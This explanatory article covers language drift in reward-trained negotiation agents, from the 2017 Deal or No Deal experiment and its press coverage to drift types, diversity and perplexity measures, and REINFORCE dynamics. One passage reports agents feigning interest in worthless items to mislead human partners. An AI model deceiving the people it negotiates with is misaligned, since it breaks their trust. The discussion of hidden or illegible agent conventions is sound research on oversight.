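# Language drift in neural agents trained to negotiate, and its relation to short and repetitive messages

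## The negotiation game and the language the agents drifted into

In language drift, an artificial agent's language moves away from the human language it first learned to imitate. Researchers see this when they take a neural network that already writes passable English, give it a task where messages matter only for getting a result, and train it further on that result. The agent can get better at the task while its sentences become ones that no person would write, or that a person would interpret differently from how the agent uses them.

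The best-known case of language drift comes from 2017, when researchers at Facebook AI Research and Georgia Tech were training agents to play a game in which they bargained over books, hats and balls. In some early runs, the agents' English broke down into repeated fragments. Newspapers reported that the machines had invented a secret language and that Facebook had shut them down. The game and the training are both fairly simple, and knowing how they worked explains most of what seems strange about the episode.

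### The rules of the game

In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) asked two players to divide a pool of five to seven items (books, hats and balls) between them, with nothing left over. Each player privately sees what each item is worth to them. The values are random, but the whole pool is always worth 10 points to each player, no item is worthless to both, and some items have value for both, so the players can't both score 10.

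Players take turns typing free text until one of them marks the deal as done. Each then separately enters the division they think they agreed on. If the entries match, each player scores the private value of their own share; otherwise, both score zero. After ten turns, the players may also give up without a deal, in which case both score zero. The game is semi-competitive because the players want different things but both lose if they fail to agree.

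One conversation between a person and a trained agent shows how the points fall. The pool held seven items.

| Item | Number in the pool | Value of each to the person | Value of each to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Hat | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Ball | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole pool | 7 | 10 in total | 10 in total |

The person opened by asking for the books and the hats, worth 9 points to the person, leaving the agent with the ball and 1 point. The agent asked for the same items, which would have reversed the scores. The person then insisted on the books and at least one other item, and the agent offered one book and the ball, which would have given the person 3 points and the agent 8. Finally, the person proposed to keep all the books and leave the rest, and the agent accepted. The person scored 6 and the agent 7. Their total of 13 was the highest possible for this pool, because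 every item went to a player who valued it at least as highly as the other did. If the person had entered "three books and the ball" by mistake after this agreement, both would have scored nothing.

The messages themselves earn no points and affect the score only by influencing the two final entries. An agent could therefore write gibberish without losing points, as long as its partner entered the matching deal.

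### From imitation to reward

Lewis and colleagues collected dialogues between human players by hiring workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They paid 15 cents a dialogue, plus a 5-cent bonus for a maximal score. They collected 5,808 dialogues over 2,236 scenarios, each consisting of one pool and one pair of value lists, and set aside 526 dialogues for testing. The dialogues averaged 6.6 turns, with 7.6 words per turn. About 80% ended in agreement, and the average score was 6.0.

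The agent first learns to imitate these people. Each dialogue yields two training examples, one from each player's side. The network receives six numbers (how many there are of each item, and what each is worth to that player) and the conversation so far, and learns to predict the next word. Another part of the network learns to use the finished conversation to predict the division that the player entered. The resulting agent, called the supervised model, writes by sampling one likely word after another.

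The model wrote good English, partly by copying. When it negotiated with a copy of itself (self-play), 76% of its messages matched one in the training data, and most of the new ones were also fluent. But it bargained poorly. In *Deal of [sic] No Deal?*, a set of slides from a talk on the project, Lewis gives the example of an agent that cheerfully agrees to a demand for everything. Lewis and colleagues point out that there are only a few ways to say yes but many ways to make a counter-offer. Any particular counter-offer is therefore much less probable than "deal", so a model that picks likely words would tend to agree.

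In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the agent repeatedly plays the game against another agent, which also starts as the supervised model. After each game, the agent receives a single reward, its own score for the deal or zero if the final entries conflict. Training then makes the words the agent sampled more probable after a good score and less probable after a bad one. This stage involves no people, and it uses no human dialogues unless the researchers add them back.

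In the published version, Lewis and colleagues ran one round of imitation after every four rounds of reinforcement learning. They also kept one agent fixed and trained only the other, because they found that the agents diverged from human language when both were updated.

### The transcript

The published paper has no example of that divergence, but Lewis put one in his slides, made up entirely of English words. One agent begins "i can i i everything else" and follows it with a long row of full stops. The other answers "balls have zero to me" and repeats "to me" until the message breaks off. The rest of the exchange varies these two lines. The first agent changes how often it writes "i", and at one point writes only a single "i" and full stops. The second switches between having "zero" and having "a ball", and repeats "to me" at the end each time.

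Lewis shows the exchange right after describing how the agents learn from rewards in self-play, and before listing two remedies, the fixed partner and the rounds of imitation. The exchange therefore presumably comes from a run that used neither remedy.

*balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, reprints a longer version of the exchange from Adrienne LaFrance's article in *The Atlantic* of 20 June 2017, where the agents are named Bob and Alice. LaFrance noticed that Alice never moves from her opening position. Even so, a Facebook spokesperson told her that conversations like this one sometimes ended in successful deals, but did not say how often. The spokesperson also described the opposite problem, in which agents bargained badly in language that people could still follow. Another of Lewis's slides looks like an example, with two agents rejecting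 each other's proposals about hats in plain English and showing no sign of reaching a deal.

It is less clear whether the repetitions meant anything. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, suggested in 2017 that saying "the" five times might be a way to ask for five copies of an item. Kahn (2026) goes further in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, translating one of Bob's lines as a claim to three items, with everything else for Alice. That could be right, since the number of i's varies from message to message, but Kahn reports no test of the translation. Alice's "to me" is less likely to be a count, because it occurs eight times in several of her messages and the pool in the published game never held more than seven items.

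### What the press reported and what the researchers said

Facebook mentioned in its June 2017 announcement of the research that agents which learned together had developed their own language for negotiating. Alarmed press coverage followed at the end of July. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) collected some of it, including a question in the *Sun* about whether machines were taking over and an Australian television channel's reference to an "artificial intelligence emergency".

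Some of the calmer coverage wrongly attributed the drift to efficiency, and the error has outlasted the panic. Rash (2017), in *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*, wrote that the agents "received points for efficiency" and no points for sticking with English. According to a headline reproduced in The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?*, Facebook killed an AI that gave up English because English was slow. Nearly nine years later, Kahn still explains the private language as the most efficient way for bots to negotiate with each other.

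Rash was right that the agents had no reward for using English, but wrong about efficiency. The reward that Lewis and colleagues describe is the value of the deal to the agent, with no bonus for speed or short messages. Batra said in a July 2017 interview with *Fast Company*'s design site, which the fact-checkers at Snopes quote at length, that "there was no reward to sticking to English language". This doesn't imply that the agents were rewarded for being brief. The transcript doesn't look brief either: Alice's lines run to about twenty words, while people in the dataset averaged fewer than eight.

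The idea of efficiency may have come from research on other games. Ryan Lowe, then a doctoral student at McGill University and an intern at OpenAI, told The Register that agents in shared environments often find it more efficient to communicate in something like Morse code. This is a reasonable general remark about agents that build a signalling system for a narrow task, but it is not evidence about what the reward in the negotiation game favoured.

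Lewis explained the supposed shutdown in a statement that Snopes printed. He said the team had rewarded the agents in some initial experiments only for achieving their goal, and after thousands of conversations with each other, the agents were using words in ways that people would not. The team wanted bots that could communicate with people, so it stopped those experiments and used additional, established techniques to keep the agents to English. "There was no panic," Lewis said, and the project went on. A Facebook spokesperson gave Rash a similar reason, that the researchers had not set out to investigate an invented language.

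The Register wrote that the team had found and fixed a software bug, and the *Fast Company* article called the missing incentive a mistake in programming. Lewis's account does not support the word "bug". The program did what it was rewarded for, and he called the outcome not "particularly surprising". Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* reported that Batra took the same position in a Facebook post, where he said that agents that invent their own language are the subject of an established subfield of AI, with publications going back decades.

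### Three kinds of drift

The drift in the Bob and Alice exchange is easy to spot, but drift can also leave sentences looking normal. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) divide drift into structural, semantic and pragmatic types. They studied a task in which a speaker describes one of two images and a listener has to pick out the right one, but their definitions also apply fairly easily to the negotiation game.

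Structural drift is a loss of fluency and grammar. One of their speakers first learned to write captions, then learned from the reward alone. It described a picture as "it is camping camping", repeating the last word many times. Alice's line about balls is the same kind of failure in a negotiation.

Semantic drift changes what words refer to but leaves the grammar intact. A speaker in the picture game used "tree" for the ground. In a negotiation over three books, three hats and a ball, an agent with this kind of drift might write "I'll take the three hats" and then enter three books for itself. If its partner has picked up the same habit, the partner enters the matching division and both score. A person in the partner's place would record the hats as the agent's, and both would get zero.

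Bluffing differs from language drift because the words keep their ordinary meanings. Lewis and colleagues found agents that feigned interest in items worthless to them so they could concede them later. In one dialogue with a person, an agent that valued only the hats first demanded everything except the ball, then settled for the hats and scored 10 out of 10. The person understood the sentences and was misled only about what the agent valued.

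In pragmatic drift, a message can be fluent and literally accurate, but a person does not understand it as the partner agent does. In the picture game, "Mike has a hat" was true of both images. A person could only guess which one was meant, yet the listener agent chose correctly because the two agents had learned together and the sentence had come to convey something more between them. A negotiating pair might similarly come to use "I'd like the books" to propose a complete split, with the books and the ball going to the speaker and the hats to the partner. A person would hear an opening request that leaves the ball undecided and might well enter the ball on their own side, which would make the deal fail.

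Lazaridou and colleagues also tested whether pragmatic drift can occur without the other two kinds. They restricted a speaker to captions that people had written for the target image, which guaranteed fluent and accurate messages, and then trained more and more of the two agents' networks on the reward. When only the part that chose among the captions was trained this way, the listener agent found the right image 88% of the time and human listeners 92%. When the image-processing networks of both agents were trained as well, the listener agent's accuracy rose to 96% and human listeners' accuracy fell to 88%. The gap is modest, and matching pictures is simpler than bargaining, but a check on the English alone would have found nothing wrong because people had written all the captions.

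## Measuring the distance between agent dialects and human negotiation

No single number measures every kind of language drift. In the picture game, people had written every caption, so the English would have passed any check, but the meanings the agents gave the captions still drifted. Researchers therefore use several measures, some of which need only the agents' transcript, while others compare it with a model of human dialogue or with how a listener interprets it. An agent dialect (the way a pair of agents writes after drift) can also differ from human negotiation simply because the agents bargain differently, and most of the measures cannot distinguish that from a change in the language.

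### Counting words

Message length is the simplest measure. If there are $M$ messages and message $i$ has $n_i$ words, the mean length is

$$\bar{n} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} n_i$$

The people in the negotiation dataset averaged 7.6 words per turn. A change in the agents' average shows that their messages have become shorter or longer, but it doesn't detect any of the three kinds of drift, because a string of random words can be as long as a coherent offer.

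The type-token ratio is the number of different words in a text, $V$, divided by the total number of words, $N$:

$$\text{TTR} = \frac{V}{N}$$

A ratio of 1 means that no word occurs twice. Word entropy also takes into account how often each word occurs:

$$H = -\sum_{w} p(w)\log_2 p(w)$$

Here $p(w)$ is the word $w$'s share of all the words in the text, and $H$ is the average unpredictability, in bits, of a word drawn at random from the text. $H$ is 1 bit for a text that uses two words equally often and 3 bits for one that uses eight equally often. A low value means a few words dominate.

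Lewis's slides contain both a drifted turn and an example of ordinary bargaining, so a small comparison is possible. The drifted turn is "balls have zero" followed by "to me" repeated nine times.

| Line | Words | Different words | Type-token ratio | Word entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drifted turn | 21 | 5 | 0.24 | 1.7 |
| "I need the hats, you can have the ball" | 9 | 8 | 0.89 | 2.9 |
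| First nine words of the drifted turn | 9 | 5 | 0.56 | 2.1 |

The drifted turn has an entropy of roughly 1.7 bits. "To" and "me" each appear 9 times in its 21 words and contribute about 0.52 bits each. The other three words appear once each and contribute about 0.21 bits each.

Cutting the drifted turn to nine words closes about half of the gap in the type-token ratio, so that half came from length alone. The ratio also falls with length in ordinary text, because people reuse words such as "the" and "you". Heaps' law, an empirical rule about vocabulary growth, puts the number of different words in a text of $N$ words at $V = KN^{\beta}$, where $K$ and $\beta$ depend on the text and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. The type-token ratio is then $KN^{\beta-1}$, which falls as $N$ grows. If $\beta$ is 0.6, doubling the text lowers the ratio by about a quarter, and ten times as much text lowers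 it by about 60%, even though the speaker hasn't changed. A comparison between agents and people therefore needs samples of equal length.

Cutting the turn short also makes the comparison slightly unfair, because its first nine words contain all its variety. The moving-average type-token ratio avoids this by sliding a fixed-length window along the text and averaging the ratios. With a nine-word window, the whole drifted turn scores 0.27, against 0.89 for the ordinary line. Two other measures also correct for length. MTLD (the measure of textual lexical diversity) is the average number of words before the ratio drops below a threshold, usually 0.72, and HD-D estimates the variety in random samples of a fixed size, usually 42 words. Both need more text than a single turn, so they work better on whole dialogues.

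The drifted turn is repetitive, but it is also nearly three times as long as the average human turn. A researcher who measured only repetition might wrongly conclude that the agents had compressed their English.

Entropy is also hard to interpret in short samples, because nine words can't have more than $\log_2 9$, or about 3.2 bits, and the ordinary line is close to that maximum. *ELCC* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024), a collection of 73 text samples from languages that artificial agents invented from scratch, also reports normalised entropy. This is the entropy divided by the highest value possible for that number of different words. The ordinary line scores 0.98 and the whole drifted turn 0.72, but the first nine words of the drifted turn score 0.91, which would look nearly human to anyone who saw only the number.

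The ratio also depends on whether punctuation counts as words. The other agent's line "i can i i everything else", which ends in a row of full stops, has a ratio of 0.67 if the full stops are excluded and below 0.3 if each one counts as a word.

Boldt and Mortensen store every word in their collection as an integer. Replacing each English word with its own number wouldn't change the ratio or the entropy, because both depend only on word counts. They also wouldn't change if an agent swapped "hats" and "books" throughout, or shuffled the words in each message. Both measures can therefore detect structural drift that takes the form of repetition or a smaller vocabulary, but they miss scrambled grammar and all semantic and pragmatic drift.

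### Entropy over whole messages

Researchers can also treat each complete message as a single item and ask how unpredictable the choice of message is:

$$H(M) = -\sum_{m} p(m)\log_2 p(m)$$

An agent that picks equally often from four stock messages has 2 bits of message entropy, however long the messages are.

Entropy over whole messages can differ greatly from word entropy. Another of Lewis's slides shows an agent answering a person with "I will take the balls and hat" four times in one negotiation. Each message has seven different words, so its type-token ratio is 1, the maximum, and its word entropy is 2.8 bits, but the entropy over the four messages is zero because they are identical.

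An agent can also have low word entropy but higher message entropy. Suppose it writes only the word "i", repeated between one and eight times, with each number equally likely. Its word entropy is zero because it uses only one word, but its message entropy is 3 bits. The 2017 transcript could show this pattern if its repetitions stood for quantities, as Batra and Kahn suggested. However, message entropy is only an upper limit on how much information the messages could convey. To show that the repetitions meant something, a researcher would have to show that their number varied with the agent's goals or with the deal it then entered.

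Estimating message entropy from counts takes a lot of data, because most long messages occur only once. A researcher who has the trained network can instead sample messages from it and average $-\log_2 p(m)$, where $p(m)$ is the probability the network assigns to message $m$. This estimate shows whether an agent has come to rely on a few stock lines, but not whether those lines are English or whether a person would understand them, so it can't detect any kind of drift by itself.

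### Comparing agents with a model of human dialogue

The measures so far involve no human standard unless someone computes them for human dialogues as well. Perplexity builds the standard in. A researcher trains a language model $q$ on human dialogues and asks how well it predicts each word $w_t$ of an agent's text from the words before it:

$$\text{PPL} = 2^{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log_2 q(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})}$$

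A perplexity of 5 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely words. Shuffled or broken sentences raise the figure, so perplexity detects structural drift much better than word counts do. It mostly misses semantic drift, because "I'll take the three hats" is equally good English whether the agent then enters hats or books. It misses pragmatic drift for the same reason.

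Low perplexity can also mislead. An agent that always wrote "deal" would be easier to predict than real people, so by this measure it would look more human than they do. The sensible baseline is the perplexity of fresh human dialogues under the same model.

Lewis and colleagues used perplexity to measure how well their agents predicted messages that people had written. On the test set, the supervised model had a perplexity of 5.47, which rose to 5.86 after reinforcement learning. In bits, the increase is about 0.10 per word, so the agent gave a human message of average length a probability roughly 40% lower than before.

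That is a small change, but this test might not reveal a large one. An agent that wrote exactly like the supervised model in half of its messages and wrote gibberish in the other half would still give each human message half of the original probability. That is a loss of one bit per message, or about 0.13 bits per word, which would raise the perplexity to only about 6.0. A perplexity of 5.86 therefore doesn't rule out a fair amount of nonsense. When Lewis and colleagues had the agent negotiate with people, few of them seemed to realise that they were talking to a machine, which is better evidence that it still wrote usable English.

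The perplexity of 5.86 also comes from a run in which the partner was fixed and the researchers mixed in rounds of imitation. They report no perplexity for the runs in which both agents learned, so there is no comparable figure for the kind of drift in the transcript.

Lewis and colleagues warn that divergence from human language need not mean worse language, because the agent may have made different strategic decisions about what to say. Another of their results supports this. They measured the average rank of complete human turns among 2,083 different human messages, where a lower rank means a more human-like agent. The rank was 522 for the supervised model and 518 after reinforcement learning, so by this measure the agent became very slightly more human-like.

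The rank rose to 844 when the supervised model used a planning method, with its parameters unchanged. The model proposed ten messages, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each, and sent the message with the best expected score. All the candidate messages still came from a network trained only on human dialogue, so the network can't have lost its ability to write English. Changing how the system chose among messages was enough to move it a long way from the human pattern.

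KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution, $P$, is from another, $Q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q)$ is the average number of extra bits needed to encode items $x$ drawn from $P$ with a code designed for $Q$. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In work on drift, $P$ usually comes from the trained agent and $Q$ from a reference model, such as the supervised model, and $x$ can be the next word or a whole message.

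Lewis and colleagues' warning applies here too, as a made-up example shows. Suppose that at some point in a negotiation the supervised model accepts half the time and makes one particular counter-offer the other half. After training, the agent accepts 10% of the time and makes the same counter-offer 90% of the time. The KL divergence is about 0.53 bits, although both messages are the same good English as before. KL divergence picks up structural drift along with other changes in what the agent tends to write, including better bargaining. It detects semantic drift only where the new use of a word changes which messages the agent sends in a given situation. If the agent sends the same messages as often as before and only the listener's reading has changed, the KL divergence is zero.

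The logarithm of an agent's perplexity under the human-trained model equals the agent's own entropy per word plus its KL divergence per word from that model. The agent that always writes "deal" gets such a good perplexity because its entropy is zero. The order of the two distributions in the KL divergence also matters. If the agent's comes first, the divergence is large when the agent writes things to which the human-trained model gives very low probability, such as gibberish. If the human distribution comes first, it is large when the agent can no longer produce what people write. Lewis and colleagues' test was of the second kind, so it penalized gibberish only lightly.

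### Checking meaning and understanding

Detecting semantic drift requires comparing a message with what it describes. Lazaridou and colleagues did this in the picture game with two scores. The first was the log probability of a message under an ordinary language model, $\log p(m)$, which falls when the English becomes unnatural. The second was its log probability under a model that also receives the target image, $\log p(m \mid i)$, which should fall when the words no longer fit the picture. Both are sums over the words of a message, so unlike perplexity they penalise longer messages.

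An ordinary captioning model scored −8.6 for fluency and −7.7 for fit. The captioning model that repeated "camping" after further training on the reward scored −442 and −280, though its drift is obvious without these scores. Drift is harder to notice in the speaker that used "tree" for the ground. It scored −10.2 for fluency and −8.8 for fit, both only slightly lower than the ordinary model's scores, and fit fell by less than fluency. An average over many messages can easily hide a change in one noun's meaning.

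For images that people had already described, Lazaridou and colleagues also counted how many of the speaker's words appeared in those descriptions. The overlap in single words was 73% for the captioning model and 33% for the "camping" speaker. It was 71% for the speaker with the misplaced tree, again close to normal.

In a negotiation, the final division could serve the same purpose as the image. The supervised model already learns to predict a division from a finished conversation, so a researcher could run it on the agents' dialogue and compare its prediction with the division the agents entered. If the agents kept agreeing with each other while the model kept predicting a different division, their words would no longer mean what they mean to people.

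Lazaridou and colleagues measured pragmatic drift as the difference between how often the partner agent and a human listener chose the right image. The difference was largest for a pair of agents that had developed a code from scratch, without English. On difficult pairs of images, the listener agent was right 98% of the time and people 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. A gap like that also appears when the message is gibberish, so it points to pragmatic drift only if the messages pass the checks on fluency and meaning.

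The same subtraction does not isolate misunderstanding in negotiations, because a negotiator can understand an offer and reject it, whereas a listener in the picture game has no reason to pick the wrong image on purpose. Lewis and colleagues' supervised model reached a matching deal in 88% of its dialogues with another supervised model and 77% of its dialogues with people, a gap of 11 points. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 90% and 67%, and the gap doubled to about 23 points. But Lewis and colleagues attributed the failures largely to aggressive tactics. People who understood the agent preferred scoring nothing to giving in. A cleaner test would be to count how often the two sides' entries conflicted, using only dialogues in which someone announced a deal.

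Judging negotiation results therefore requires several measures. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019), which also trains agents on *Deal or No Deal?*, uses perplexity as a sign of human-like replies, reward and agreement as signs of bargaining strength, and diversity to tell whether an agent has found a new strategy or only repeats dull replies and gives in. An agent that accepts every offer would score well on agreement but poorly on reward and diversity.

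### Recent measurements of language-model agents

More recent research applies text statistics to conversations between large language models. In *CORE*, a paper presented at the computational linguistics conference EACL, Pandey, Yang and colleagues (2026) paired eight open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and recorded 5,760 ten-turn conversations. A one-sentence prompt told the models to solve a puzzle together (the cooperative condition), outwit an opponent in a negotiation (competitive), or just chat (neutral).

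Their CORE score multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{CORE} = \frac{H(C)}{\log K_{\max}} \times (1-r)^{\alpha} \times (1-s)^{\beta}$$

The first term is the entropy over clusters of similar conversations, $H(C)$, divided by its maximum. In the second, $r$ is the share of word sequences that occur more than once. In the third, $s$ is the average similarity in meaning between one message and the next. A higher score means more varied talk. If the sequences are pairs of adjacent words, 17 of the 20 pairs in the drifted turn from 2017 are repeats, so $1-r$ is 0.15. With $\alpha$ around 2, the middle term is about 0.02. The ordinary line about hats repeats no pair, so its middle term is 1.

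The exponent $\beta$ comes from Heaps' law, and $\alpha$ comes from Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is proportional to $1/r_w^{\alpha}$, where $r_w$ is the word's rank, counting from the most common. A larger $\alpha$ means that the top few words take up more of the text. Pandey and colleagues fit both exponents to the conversations they are scoring. An odd side effect is that a faster-growing vocabulary raises $\beta$, which makes the penalty for similar messages harsher.

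| Average over model pairs | Cooperative | Competitive | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 0.163 | 0.155 | 0.247 |
| Zipf exponent | 2.03 | 1.97 | 1.90 |
| Heaps exponent | 0.604 | 0.600 | 0.637 |
| Different words | 1,059 | 1,163 | 1,699 |

Pandey and colleagues show most clearly that casual chat was more varied than either the cooperative or the competitive game, with the highest CORE score and the fastest vocabulary growth. They also conclude that cooperation goes with more repetition and a faster-growing vocabulary, and competition with less repetition and a more constrained vocabulary, but their numbers support only part of this. In the significance tests in the preprint (Pandey, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the Heaps exponents did not differ detectably between the two games (p = 0.84), and the competitive conversations used a larger number of different words. The difference in Zipf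 exponents was small (p = 0.037) and would not be significant after correcting for the three comparisons they made.

Pandey and colleagues collected no human conversations for comparison, so none of this measures a distance from human negotiation. Their Zipf exponents are about 2, compared with the value of 1 they give for natural language, but without human dialogues fitted in the same way, it is hard to know whether the difference comes from the models or the fitting method. Their program also discards punctuation, so it would have ignored the rows of full stops in the 2017 transcript.

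The study doesn't involve any training either. Pandey and colleagues sample from finished models, whose weights stay fixed. Some pairs still repeated themselves. In one competitive conversation with a CORE score of 0.004, two models took turns offering each other a great deal and kept reusing the same two fluent messages. Repetition on that scale evidently doesn't require a reward or a partner that learns, and it can happen in good English.

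*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, October 2026) looked at language over a longer period. Five coding agents work on programming tasks under private deadlines and bargain for time on a shared computer. Each agent has credits to bid with, can send private messages, and then votes on the order of turns. After each task, or "subrun", the agents write a report on how it went and carry their memories into the next, for up to four subruns.

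Across subruns, the phrasing stayed much the same. Kumar and colleagues compared the agents' texts by the words they contained and by their three-unit sequences, and both kinds of similarity stayed high and flat. The exception was the share of new vocabulary, which fell from about 50% to about 12%. They describe the overall result as a lack of linguistic drift. The text they measured was the negotiators' private reasoning, not the messages they sent to each other, so the result doesn't directly show how the agents' dialect developed. (Whether people can follow such reasoning is a separate question, which needs tests of legibility.)

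Much of the fall in new vocabulary may be ordinary, because any text introduces fewer new words as it goes on. Under Heaps' law with $\beta$ at 0.6, if we cut a text into equal stretches, about 52% of the different words in the second stretch would be new, compared with about 18% in the twenty-second. The agents were also discussing the same queue, bids and deadlines throughout. To show that their language had narrowed unusually, one would need to compare them with people, or agents without memory, negotiating over the same number of rounds.

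The agents' shared conventions also changed while their phrasing stayed stable, so word statistics would show almost none of the change. One agent proposed settling ties by task number, and another later cited this as the board's established rule. A newcomer could read every word of the later message and still not know where the rule came from or how binding it was.

Kumar and colleagues used existing models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and describe no training or weight updates. The changes they observed came from what the agents remembered and wrote down. Therefore, neither their study nor CORE tests the process that produced the 2017 transcript, in which rewards changed the agents' parameters.

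It is unclear whether anyone has published a direct comparison of word entropy and type-token ratio between negotiators that learned together and a human-like baseline, such as the supervised model they started from. Lewis and colleagues don't report one. *Rethinking Action Spaces* measures diversity, but it evaluates every agent against the same supervised partner, not against one that learned alongside it. The figures for the drifted turn describe 21 words that Lewis chose for a slide, so they don't show how repetitive the jointly trained agents were on average.

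## Why a reward for the deal leaves the wording free

The agents in *Deal or No Deal?* earned points only for the final division, so the reward did nothing to keep their English from changing. That alone doesn't explain why it changed, since a reward that ignores wording could also leave the wording as it was. The way training turns one score into changes to individual words helps explain the drift.

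### One score for every word

Lewis and colleagues trained their agent with REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 and the basic form of what researchers call a policy-gradient method. The policy is the set of probabilities that the network gives to each possible next word, and the method adjusts those probabilities by trial and error:

1. The agent plays one whole dialogue, drawing each of its words at random according to the network's probabilities.
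2. Both players enter a division, and the agent receives its score, $r$.
3. The training program subtracts $\mu$, the running mean of the scores from earlier dialogues. The difference, $r-\mu$, is the advantage.
4. If the advantage is positive, the program changes the network's parameters so that every word the agent wrote becomes more probable in the place where it wrote it. If the advantage is negative, every one of those words becomes less probable.

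As a formula, the change in the parameters $\theta$ after one dialogue is

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_{t} \gamma^{T-t}\,(r-\mu)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, g)$$

The sum runs over the agent's own words $x_t$. The partner's words appear only in the context $x_{<t}$, alongside the agent's item counts and values $g$. Moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta$ makes the word more probable. Lewis and colleagues set the step size $\alpha$ to 0.1 and the discount factor $\gamma$ to 0.95, which gives somewhat more weight to words near the end of a dialogue of length $T$.

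Suppose the running mean is 5. A deal worth 7 has an advantage of 2, so all the agent's words become more likely. A deal worth 4 has an advantage of −1, so they all become less likely, even though the players agreed. Conflicting entries score zero, for an advantage of −5, and reduce the words' probability the most. If the mean were not subtracted, no score would be negative, so every deal would make its words more likely and a failed dialogue would change nothing. Subtracting it makes the updates less noisy and leaves their average direction the same.

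The agent receives a single reward for everything it wrote in a dialogue. Human dialogues in the dataset averaged about 50 words, so an agent that did half the talking would write about 25 words per reward. The credit assignment problem is working out which of many choices produced an outcome, and apart from the discount, REINFORCE does nothing to solve it within a single dialogue. *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* argues that this problem makes learning slow and poor in longer conversations, which can run to hundreds of words.

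Suppose the agent happens to sample the message "i want the hats hats, you get the rest". The partner agrees, and the agent scores 7 against a running mean of 5. The request contributed to that score by getting the agent the hats. The second "hats" was an accident and contributed nothing, but the update raises the probability of both the request and the repeated word.

Asking for valuable items goes with higher scores, so over enough dialogues the updates make that choice more likely overall. The doubled word turns up in good and bad dialogues alike, so the increases and decreases in its probability should cancel on average. A single training run can still end up far from that average.

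### A toy case with two wordings

Take an agent that makes only one choice, between an ordinary English wording and an odd one. The partner reacts to both in the same way, so they earn the same reward. The English wording starts with a probability of 0.9 and the odd one with 0.1. These probabilities come from two adjustable numbers, the logits $\theta_E$ and $\theta_O$, through the softmax function:

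$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_E}+e^{\theta_O}}$$

After a dialogue with advantage $A$, REINFORCE adds $\alpha A(1-\pi_i)$ to the logit of the wording the agent used and subtracts $\alpha A\pi_j$ from the logit of the one it didn't use. If the step size $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the advantage is 2, then $\alpha A = 1$.

If the agent used the odd wording and got a good score, the logit for the odd wording rises by 0.9 and the logit for the English wording falls by 0.9. If it used the English wording and got a good score, the English logit rises by only 0.1 and the odd logit falls by 0.1. A bad score reverses the signs of these changes.

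| Wording used | Advantage | Probability of the odd wording afterwards | Probability of the English wording afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| English | 2 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Odd | −2 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| English | −2 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

One success with the odd wording raises its probability from 0.10 to about 0.40, while one success with the English wording raises its probability only from 0.90 to about 0.92. The odd wording gains more from each success but is used less often. These two effects cancel exactly, so on average the reward doesn't move the logits towards either wording. The expected change in the English logit is $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times (-0.9) = 0$, and the expected change in the odd wording's logit is also zero.

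Each run follows one sequence of samples, not the average over all sequences. If every dialogue is a success of this size, about 55% of runs will use the English wording all ten times and end with its probability at about 0.97. In about 3% of runs, the odd wording comes up three times in a row at the start, and its probability rises to 0.40, then 0.69, then 0.81. By then the agent usually writes the odd wording, and it would have to sample English several times by chance to return to it.

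The expected change is exactly zero for the logits but not quite zero for the probabilities. Because the softmax function is curved, the expected probability of the odd wording after one success is 0.115, slightly above its starting value. With steps a tenth of the size, the rise is only about 0.0001, so it matters little when training uses small steps.

For the example to work, scores must also vary for reasons other than wording. If every dialogue scored 7, the running mean would settle at 7, the advantage would be zero and training would change nothing. In the real game, scores vary with the random item values and the partner's replies.

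*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical analysis of reward training for language models, compares this wandering to genetic drift, in which a gene variant with no effect on survival spreads through a population by chance. Averaging each update over $G$ samples shrinks the fluctuations in proportion to $1/\sqrt{G}$, so 64 samples would cut them to an eighth. Lewis and colleagues updated the agent after each complete dialogue, without averaging over several. But they also doubled the logits when sampling words, which makes rare choices rarer. In the toy case, the odd wording would then appear about once in 82 dialogues instead of once in ten.

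The balance between wordings also changes when some messages fail. Suppose the English wording has probability 0.8, an equally good odd wording has 0.1, and a garbled message that always fails has 0.1. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 0.9. The expected changes in the logits, before multiplying by the step size, are +0.08 for English, +0.01 for the odd wording and −0.09 for the garbled message. Both successful wordings gain, but English gains eight times as much because the agent uses it eight times as often.

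Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, proved a general version of this for a related family of algorithms. Once a model gives only correct answers, every way of dividing its probability among them has the same reward. While the model still makes mistakes, the expected update widens the gap between a more likely correct answer and a less likely one. In a small simulation, several correct answers started with equal probability. One got ahead by chance, and training then concentrated on it.

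*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves an even stronger result for REINFORCE with small enough steps and no penalty for leaving the starting model. Its theorem on collapse implies that, with endless training, the policy ends up on a single option with probability 1. Lewis and colleagues, by contrast, used 4,086 simulated conversations.

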